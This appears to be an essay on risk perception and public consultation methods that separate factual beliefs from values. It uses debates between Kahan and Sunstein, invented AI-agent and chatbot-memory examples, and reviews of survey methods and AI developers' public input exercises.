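Dan Kahan, who ran the nanotechnology experiment, reviewed Sunstein's book with Slovic and two other colleagues. Their review, *Fear of Democracy* (2005), argued that people form beliefs about danger that fit their view of how society should work. Someone who admires business leaders and trusts markets may think industry is safe because calls to regulate it seem to question both, while a person who blames industry for inequality may more readily believe that it poisons people.

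Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* contrasts three theories of how people judge risk. A "rational weigher" compares costs and benefits, and feels afraid only if the costs are greater. An "irrational weigher", the kind of person Sunstein describes, feels afraid early on and lets the fear replace the comparison. Kahan's "cultural evaluator" considers what her society would express by allowing the activity, and her emotions help her see whether that fits her values. In this theory, fear can be a sensible response to a threat to something she cares about.

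If Kahan is right, experts who overrule the public may be cutting the law off from people's ideas of a good society as well as correcting their figures. But Kahan and colleagues saw a possible advantage for Sunstein, since deciding by dry calculation might spare a country a bitter fight over whose way of life the law endorses. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan suggested that this might be the "knock-down defense" of Sunstein's position.

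Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture shapes beliefs about risk through the limits of human reasoning, and so is not an alternative to those limits as an explanation. For example, people pick up fears from those around them. He thought the resulting beliefs deserved no more respect in lawmaking than those produced by any other bias.

*Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) argued that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing culturally grounded beliefs about risk. Kahan and Slovic conceded that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to want respect for every such belief, however wrong.

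After that concession, the two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sunstein is right that a wrong estimate is wrong wherever it came from, but a regulator who corrects it still doesn't know what the person would want instead. In the earlier inequality, an analyst would correct p, the believed chance of harm, and keep the person's weights, H and B. If the person's worldview shaped all three, accepting a new p might lead her to rethink the weights as well.

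In a later summary of the dispute, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan wrote that Sunstein's plan presupposed that all disagreements between experts and the public came from the public's limited rationality. The plan doesn't need an assumption that strong, because even if many disagreements came from values, experts could still supply the probabilities, provided that somebody else decided how much each harm matters.

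### Two harms with the same expected damage

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent act on its customers' accounts. The agent can cause two kinds of harm:

| All figures invented | Lockouts | Lost savings |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Wrongly freezes accounts for a day | Sends savings where nobody can recover them |
| Chance in any year | Certain | 1 in 100 |
| Customers affected | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
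| Loss to each | Inconvenience worth £10 | £100,000 |
| Expected damage a year | £10 million | £10 million |

The bank can afford to have staff check the agent's decisions for only one of these harms. Helen, a member of its customer panel, wants them to check transfers, to protect savings. Is she making a mistake, since the expected damage is the same for each harm?

She has at least one good reason, which is that a pound matters more to someone who has few left. Suppose each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, and every customer starts with £101,000. Losing £100,000 leaves £1,000, which is about 6.7 halvings. Losing £10 is about 0.00014 of a halving. The expected harm from each problem is then

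lost savings: 0.01 × 10,000 × 6.66 ≈ 666

lockouts: 1,000,000 × 0.000143 ≈ 143

On this measure, the lost savings are nearly five times as bad. Sunstein could accept this, because people who insure their homes pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. *Laws of Fear* also allows special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Breyer's argument would count against Helen only if she wanted the bank to spend far more on the lost savings than this difference justifies, say £500 million a year.

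The permanence of the lost savings gives her another reason. The bank will notice the lockouts quickly, reopen the accounts and improve the agent, but it can't learn from the lost savings until 10,000 people have lost them. If the true chance of that loss might be well above 1 in 100, checking transfers now gives the bank time to find out.

Slovic and Fischhoff would also want to know who agreed to which risks. If the agent handles everyone's savings without their consent, Helen can object that 10,000 people might be ruined to make banking cheaper for the rest. But if only customers who accepted the agent in return for lower fees could lose their savings, while the lockouts affected everyone, fairness might favour preventing the lockouts, so the richer idea of risk doesn't always make a concentrated harm seem worse.

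Kahan's theory predicts that panel members will also disagree about the table. Someone who distrusts banks may put the chance of lost savings at 1 in 10, while someone who resents regulation may put it at 1 in 10,000. At most one of these estimates can be right, though both people's views of banking may deserve consideration.

Helen would be making a mistake if she chose the checks because she had just read about an AI agent breaking into a company and now thought the loss of savings was almost certain. Her choice might still be reasonable for the reasons above, but that belief wouldn't support it.

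She could also count the same feature twice. Suppose the bank's analyst had already multiplied the lost savings by five because ruin hurts more than inconvenience. If Helen multiplied the result by five again for the same reason, she would be giving ruin 25 times its value in pounds. Similarly, if a scoring system doubles a harm's weight for being "irreversible", again for being "uncontrollable" and again for being "dreaded", the harm gets eight times its original weight. That would be fair if these were three separate objections. But if people dread the loss, and call it uncontrollable, only because nobody can undo it, the system should have doubled the weight once.

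### Training on other people's work

Disputes about copyright are harder to fit into such a table. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Of the public respondents, 90% were against and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners.

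Ignorance is a poor explanation for the public's answer. The researchers excluded practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below three out of five, and most of the remaining practitioners still opposed training without consent. About 30% of the public respondents worked in other parts of the technology industry, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them and the other public respondents. Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to become better informed about AI. That may be true for other subjects in their survey, but there is little sign that better information would settle this one.

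Facts could still change some people's minds. An illustrator who objects because she expects to lose commissions might relent if good evidence showed she wouldn't. Someone who thinks a model stores a copy of every book might object less after learning how training works. But the novelist mentioned earlier, who objects to a company using her work even if the model never repeats it, would still expect the company to ask her permission, however strong the evidence that the model is useful.

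Practitioners have something to gain from the opposite view. Loakman and Lin note that many have well-paid jobs and that easier access to data could help their careers. They also suggest that practitioners may know how slow and expensive it is to trace copyright holders, so their view may reflect relevant knowledge as well as self-interest. A rule requiring consent could also favour companies in countries with weaker copyright laws.

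Having a stake in the outcome doesn't make someone's argument wrong. Members of the public have a stake too, since many fear that AI will take their jobs. The 64% of practitioners who opposed training without consent are harder to suspect of self-interest, because they supported a restriction that might make their own work more difficult.

None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of what either group thinks, because Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, made up of people they could easily reach. They recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website where people fill in one another's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and over half were millennials.

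The sample seems to have been unusually pessimistic about AI. Among the public respondents, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 39% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026. The questions and countries were different, but 44 points is a large gap. People who are angry about AI may have been more willing to fill in the survey.

If only half of the public opposed training without consent, opponents would have to have been nine times as likely as everyone else to take part in the survey to make up 90% of respondents (90 ÷ 10). That seems unlikely, so a majority of the kind of people the survey reached probably do object. For practitioners, the figure is only 1.8 times (64 ÷ 36), which is quite possible. The survey is therefore better evidence that most of the public objects than that most practitioners do, and it is weak evidence of the exact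 size of the gap between them.

### Telling a mistake from a value

We can find out what a judgement rests on by asking whether the person would give it up on learning the relevant fact. Suppose Helen is told, and believes, that the chance of lost savings is 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected damage from lost savings falls to £100,000, far below that from the lockouts even if she gives lost savings five times the weight. If she now wants the checks on lockouts, her earlier choice depended on the probability.

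If she doesn't change her mind, she may be relying on a value. Kahan and colleagues expected many people to keep their preferences and say that their values justified them whatever the facts. But a preference isn't automatically a good basis for a rule just because someone keeps it after every correction. Someone who accepts that the agent harms nobody but still wants to ban it may simply dislike banks, and someone who accepts that it will ruin thousands of people but opposes any checks may not care enough about them. Other people can question the values behind both preferences.

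A sound judgement should also hold across equivalent descriptions. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of making a disastrous transfer and a 1% chance of making a disastrous investment. A check that prevents the bad transfers can be described as "eliminating transfer disasters" or as "roughly halving the risk of disaster". If Helen supports the check only under the first description, her support depends partly on the wording. Bennett describes research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that may explain this. People value cutting a risk from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although the reduction is the same size.

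The descriptions have to be equivalent, though. If the bank has ten million customers, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing their savings in any year. That sounds much less alarming than a 1 in 100 chance that 10,000 people lose their savings, but it leaves out that they would all lose them together. Helen could reasonably react differently to the two if she thinks a shared disaster is worse than the same losses spread over many years.

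Another test is whether the person judges similar harms alike. Suppose Helen wants staff to check an AI agent's transfers, but not those of a human clerk or older software that makes the same mistakes equally often. She might have a good reason, such as that the agent could repeat one error in thousands of accounts before anyone noticed. If she can't name a difference, she should change one of her judgements, although consistency alone doesn't determine which.

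The same question applies to training data. Loakman and Lin mention that Anthropic bought printed books and scanned them to train its models. A novelist should accept this if she objects only to piracy, but not if she insists on consent. A practitioner who thinks companies may train on novels without asking should be willing to let a rival train on her own published code, or explain why her code deserves more protection than a novel.

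## How can public input separate facts from values?

The organisers of a large consultation can't take each person through new facts one at a time, as an interviewer could with Helen, so they have to write questions that separate facts from values. Researchers who study energy, health and the environment have developed several ways to do this.

### Rating the consequences before choosing

Peter Neijens and two Dutch colleagues developed the information-choice questionnaire in the early 1980s to find out how people in the Netherlands wanted to generate electricity. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), in *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation*, used it to study carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from fuel and buries it.

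Respondents first learn what problem they have to solve and why these options are on the list. They then read about the consequences of each option, which experts supply, and decide how much each consequence matters by rating it from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage). After that, they grade each option as a whole, choose one and name any they find unacceptable.

The preparation took much longer than the survey. Three experts defined the problem as a choice among six forms of carbon capture that could each cut Dutch emissions by 20%. The researchers interviewed 14 experts about the consequences, had seven check the results, and rewrote them in plain language. They tested the questionnaire on 23 teenagers in vocational education and 100 other people before sending it to a representative sample of 995.

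One option was to turn natural gas into electricity in small fuel cells and bury the carbon dioxide. Respondents rated nine consequences, including these:

| What respondents read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generating electricity would emit less than a twentieth as much carbon dioxide as existing plants | +6.5 |
| Households would pay about a fifth more for energy, and businesses about half more | −3.9 |
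| Gas from abroad would make the energy supply less reliable | −3.2 |
| Laying new electricity and hot-water lines would cause inconvenience | −2.5 |

The nine average ratings add up to +3.6, so the advantages slightly outweighed the disadvantages. Respondents gave the option an average grade of 6.5 out of 10. If experts later revised the price, researchers would mainly need to ask about that consequence again.

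However, people's ratings of the consequences only moderately predicted their overall grades. The researchers suggest that the briefing left out arguments that mattered to respondents, or that some people hadn't yet made up their minds.

Another 327 people answered a conventional questionnaire. Depending on the option, 60% to 91% said they had not heard of it, yet 63% to 77% graded it. When they graded the options again within 12 minutes, their first grades explained only 9% of the variation in their second (a correlation of 0.3). De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call such answers "totally worthless" for predicting future opinion.

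When people graded six options twice, with only an irritating and irrelevant task in between, the average grades of four options fell. Reading a little information between the two grades would have been a good reason to change one, but these people had read none. Asking the informed respondents to grade the options twice as well would show whether information made their answers more stable or only different.

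### Starting with what people already believe

The Dutch experts decided what respondents needed to know. Researchers who use the mental models method also investigate what people already believe. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out this method in *Risk Communication* (2002).

Experts begin by drawing a diagram of what causes a risk and what can reduce it. Interviewers then ask members of the public open questions, such as "Tell me about radon", and follow up on whatever they mention, to avoid suggesting ideas to them. After 20 or 30 interviews, people usually mention few new beliefs. The researchers then give a questionnaire to a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is. Finally, they write a briefing that covers the gaps and mistakes most likely to affect people's decisions, and test it on readers.

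The work on radon revealed a mistake that experts might not have thought to correct. Radon decays within days, and better ventilation can solve a radon problem, but some people believed that the gas contaminated a house permanently and so saw little point in testing for it. When researchers asked what a homeowner could do about a high level, nearly everyone who had read a booklet based on the method knew that a contractor could fix it, compared with about half of those who had read the US government's booklet.

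This is good evidence that the method can produce a better briefing, but readers' knowledge doesn't show what they would decide. For a consultation on chatbot memory, the interviews might reveal that people think starting a new chat deletes everything. A list of technical facts could easily fail to address that mistake.

### Putting a weight on each difference

Structured decision making helps people weigh one aim against another. It draws on Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), and Robin Gregory and colleagues give a full account in *Structured Decision Making* (2012). Participants say what they want to achieve before they discuss any options. They agree on a measure for each aim and draw up options, and experts estimate how each option would perform. Participants then weigh the differences, choose an option and decide how to monitor it.

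Suppose a panel is considering whether a chatbot should save notes about its users automatically or only after they switch the feature on. The panel cares about time saved and about notes that strangers get to see:

| All figures invented | Automatic notes | Notes only if switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per user each month | 30 | 10 |
| Users whose notes strangers see, per million each year | 40 | 8 |

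The organiser asks each person to divide 100 points between gaining those 20 minutes and preventing those 32 exposures, because asking whether privacy matters more than convenience would be too vague. Amira gives 40 points to the time and 60 to the exposures, so she prefers that notes stay off unless users switch them on.

Her answer implies 2 points for each minute (40 ÷ 20) and about 1.9 for each exposure (60 ÷ 32), if each minute counts as much as any other, and likewise each exposure. If a better study found that automatic notes would expose 10 users per million instead of 40, they would still gain 40 points for time but lose only about 4 for the two extra exposures. Amira should then prefer them, although her values haven't changed.

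Planners have used the method in real disputes. In the 1990s, a committee that included residents, officials and the power company used it to plan how much water to release from a dam on the Alouette River in British Columbia, and reached agreement. No similar committee tried to settle the same dispute without the method, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

It also demands a lot from participants. Fischhoff notes of a related technique that breaking a complex choice into manageable parts means answering many simple, formal and precise questions. This may suit a panel that meets over several weekends better than an online poll.

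### Who decides what to analyse?

In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council advised regulators to clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Fischhoff thought this distinction could clarify debates about risk but could never be complete, because somebody first has to decide which problem the facts should address.

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, another Council committee recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. Analysts use systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, experts and the people affected discuss which questions need answers, what the results mean and what to ask next.

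For example, engineers might study how often hackers steal a chatbot's saved notes. In the discussion, a woman who has left a violent partner might ask whether someone who shares her tablet can read the notes. The analysts would then have a factual question that the engineers might never have considered.

*Understanding Risk* offers a way to organise a whole decision. It doesn't provide a questionnaire, and no single trial could show whether it works.

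### What AI developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot, then used the most widely supported rules to fine-tune a model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). In a 2025 study, OpenAI asked people to rank possible answers and compared their rankings with the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

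| Exercise | What participants were shown | What they judged | Were their beliefs about AI measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A short description of the chatbot, with optional answers to common questions | Whether they agreed with short rules | Only whether they had recently read about and discussed generative AI |
| OpenAI | Users' requests, each with four possible answers | Which answers were better, and why | No test reported, though written reasons may reveal some beliefs |
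| Klingefjord and colleagues | A user's question, then invented stories about people whose values changed | What matters in answering, and which values are wiser | No test reported |

None of the three exercises gave participants a factual briefing like the Dutch one. Each dealt with factual premises in a different way.

Huang and colleagues screened out people with little exposure to generative AI because earlier trials had produced poor answers. This may have removed some careless respondents, but someone can read about chatbots and discuss them with friends while still believing that chatbots look up answers in a database.

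Software divided the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Agreement of 90% and 80% would give a score of 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but a rule can score well because both groups make the same mistake. One rule that passed was that the model should avoid giving information unless it was highly confident that the information was valid. People may have supported this because they overestimated how well a model can judge its own accuracy.

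The organisers removed some proposals, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because they thought changing the model's rules couldn't achieve them. They were correcting a factual premise, but the person who proposed the rule had no chance to suggest an alternative, such as having the chatbot urge users to report crimes themselves. The correction could also become outdated, since an AI agent with access to email could report a crime.

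Ranking answers, as OpenAI's participants did, takes less technical knowledge than voting on rules. A person can prefer a polite refusal to a rude one without knowing how a model works. But she may not notice that an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, and she can't see the effect of giving similar answers to millions of people.

OpenAI's staff considered some of those facts later, when they weighed participants' preferences against risks that didn't show up in the data, such as large-scale manipulation under a more permissive rule. This division of labour is sensible if the company's estimates are right, but participants didn't learn the estimates or get to say whether knowing them would change their minds.

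OpenAI also inferred general rules from the rankings without checking them with participants, though its earlier pilot studies had asked people to review proposed rules. Because OpenAI published the data from the 2025 study, other researchers could look for claims about how chatbots work in the reasons participants wrote, then compare the rankings of people who made different claims.

The interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues come closest to isolating values. A chatbot asked people what they pay attention to when making a choice and filtered out anything useful only as a means to something else. In the researchers' example, someone who wants to reconnect with a friend needs a restaurant that is open, but she values the intimacy it allows. The chatbot then wrote up each value as a short list. Participants read stories about people moving from one value to another and voted on whether those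 people had become wiser.

A value can still contain a factual premise after this filtering. One participant wanted the system to help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. That assumes she knows such people and that talking to them would help her, but she may live among people who would punish her for asking. The votes also depended on stories written by GPT-4, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. In their survey, 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair, but this doesn't show that their factual premises were right.

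The British government's 2026 consultation separated facts from values a little more by asking about risky chatbot features and a minimum age in different questions. Analysts could compare each person's two answers, but they would still need evidence about which features do the most harm.

### Rewriting a question about memory

Suppose a pollster wants to ask: "Should chatbots be allowed to remember what you say?" One respondent may think of notes that help a chatbot to continue last week's conversation, while another imagines a model repeating her secrets to strangers. A better version would start by checking what people believe:

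*When you start a new conversation with a chatbot that has memory switched on, what can it use from earlier ones?*

- *Nothing, because it forgets everything*
- *Notes or records that the software has saved*
- *Everything, because the model learns from each conversation as it happens*
- *Not sure*

The second answer is right for most such products. Respondents would then read a short description:

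*A chatbot can use what you say for the rest of the same conversation. Its software may also save notes for later conversations. The company may keep a record of what you said, and may use that record to train a later model. If it deletes the record after training, the model may still retain what it learned.*

Next comes a conditional question for each kind of storage, which asks people to suppose that certain facts are true:

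- *If the chatbot used what you said only until the conversation ended, should the company allow this?*
- *If the software saved notes that you could read and delete, should it do so automatically, only after asking you, or never?*
- *If the company kept a record for 30 days to investigate misuse, should it do so for every conversation, only after asking you, or never?*
- *If the company could not fully remove what a model had learned from your conversation, should it train on that conversation without asking you, only after asking you, or never?*

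Each question would also offer "no opinion". To see whether the new version makes a difference, the pollster asks 1,000 people the belief question and then divides them at random. Half answer the original question, while the others read the description and answer the conditional ones. The results might look like this:

| Belief before the description (all figures invented) | People | Original question: allow memory | Accept saved notes, at least after asking | Accept training without asking |
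|---|---|---|---|---|
| It forgets everything | 300 | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| It can use saved notes or records | 250 | 64% | 72% | 24% |
| The model learns everything at once | 250 | 28% | 68% | 20% |
| Not sure | 200 | 45% | 65% | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50% | 69% | 22% |

Answers to the original question suggest that the public is evenly divided. Answers to the conditional questions show that most people accept saved notes, at least if the chatbot asks first, and that few accept training without permission. People who thought a model learned everything at once were much more likely than others to reject "memory", but about equally likely to accept saved notes.

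Each percentage comes from 100 to 150 people, so its margin of error is about 8 to 10 points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 65% and 72%, but the 40-point difference between 28% and 68% is too large for that.

The second half of the sample read a description and also answered a narrower question, so either or both could have caused that 40-point difference. The pollster could separate the two effects by asking a third group the conditional questions without the description. Repeating the belief question at the end would show who had understood and accepted the description.

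If the groups still disagreed about saved notes after accepting the same facts, their disagreement would be more likely to come from a difference in values. But they might still disagree about a fact the description left out, such as how often hackers steal saved notes.

### Are facts and values too entangled to separate?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that words such as "cruel" describe and evaluate at the same time. "Harm" and "safe" do the same in questions about AI. Someone who asks whether chatbot memory is safe has already made assumptions about which outcomes count as harmful and how rare they need to be.

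Even the choice of a statistic can depend on values. Fischhoff gives the example of American coal mines, where accidental deaths over 30 years fell substantially per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee, because each miner produced more coal. Both figures were correct. The first may matter more to a government that needs a certain amount of coal, and the second to a union leader.

The best way to separate facts from values is to replace the disputed word with a specific event. Instead of asking how many users are "harmed" by AI memory, a survey can ask how many have had their health notes read by a stranger. People can then say how bad that is. But someone still has to choose the events, and a list of only security breaches would leave out users who feel watched.

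Worry is particularly hard to classify. A man who wrongly believes that a chatbot will repeat his secrets may still lose sleep over it. Fischhoff counts concern about a technology among its harms, but calls it controversial to include concern that people would not feel if they had the best available information. So experts can establish that the man is mistaken without settling whether his lost sleep should count.

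Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful even without a sharp line between them. Pollsters need only separate questions on which evidence could change people's answers, such as whether a model learns from each conversation as it happens, from questions that would remain open even if everyone accepted the same evidence.

### Who writes the briefing?

Even an accurate briefing can influence people's answers through what it includes. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen describe an American survey in which people chose the best way to address global warming. Of those given no information, 49% chose renewable energy and 6% chose carbon capture, compared with 25% and 16% of those given information about prices and emissions. They also describe a British citizens' panel that became more favourable to carbon capture after learning about global warming, then less favourable after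 an independent expert criticised the technology.

The Dutch questionnaire had safeguards against this, and a committee judged the final text to be impartial. But two Shell employees sat on that committee, and a national carbon capture programme helped pay for the study. The most important restriction was that all six options involved carbon capture. Respondents who preferred wind power could call an option unacceptable but couldn't choose wind. The researchers acknowledged that a wider choice might change the results, and *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands* describes a later questionnaire that included wind, biomass, nuclear power and energy efficiency.

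Another objection to briefings, from Klingefjord and colleagues, is that organisers who select the experts in advance may fail to recognise expertise among the participants. In their own exercise, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top of the ranking, although nobody had labelled her an expert. That is a good reason to let participants add to a briefing, but nobody can learn from personal experience how often a chatbot leaks notes.

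For a question about AI, organisers could ask critics and developers to agree on a briefing text, publish it and let participants request missing facts. They could also write two accurate briefings with different emphases and randomly assign each participant one of them. If support for a rule was 70% after one and 45% after the other, they should report both figures. Matching results would be reassuring, but both briefings might have left out the same important fact.

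### When experts disagree and respondents get tired

Experts may not agree on what the briefing should say. The Dutch researchers expressed some uncertainty as a range, telling respondents that the Netherlands had room for at least 50 years' worth of carbon dioxide from the fuel cells, and possibly 250. But a range can be too narrow. Fischhoff shows that even in physics, the best estimates of constants such as the speed of light often fell outside the ranges that earlier physicists had thought likely.

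Conditional questions let people say what they want without having to decide which expert is right. A survey could ask whether a chatbot should save notes automatically if strangers saw the notes of one user in 1,000 each year, then ask again for one in 100,000. If someone gives the same answer both times, their view doesn't depend on which expert estimate within that range is correct.

The number of questions soon becomes unmanageable, though. Three disputed facts with two possible answers each produce eight combinations, and asking about four kinds of storage under each would take 32 questions. The pollster could assign each respondent to one combination at random, but a sample of 1,000 would then leave only 125 people for each combination.

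Long briefings also tire people. The Dutch respondents rated 8 to 12 consequences for each of six options, plus nine consequences of global warming and five of carbon capture in general. That is 62 to 86 ratings, not counting any overall grades. Fischhoff warns that a question which specifies every detail can overwhelm people, and suggests simplifying the questions or giving people more help with them.

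Shortening the briefing can also leave people with too little information. In another Dutch study that de Best-Waldhober and Daamen describe, more than a third of 112 people who had read about carbon storage said they still didn't know enough to form an opinion. Pollsters can use mental models interviews to find the few facts most likely to change people's answers, and pay respondents for their time. They should also report how many people drop out. If most of those who abandon a long questionnaire are busy parents, the remaining answers may be well informed but no longer represent the public.
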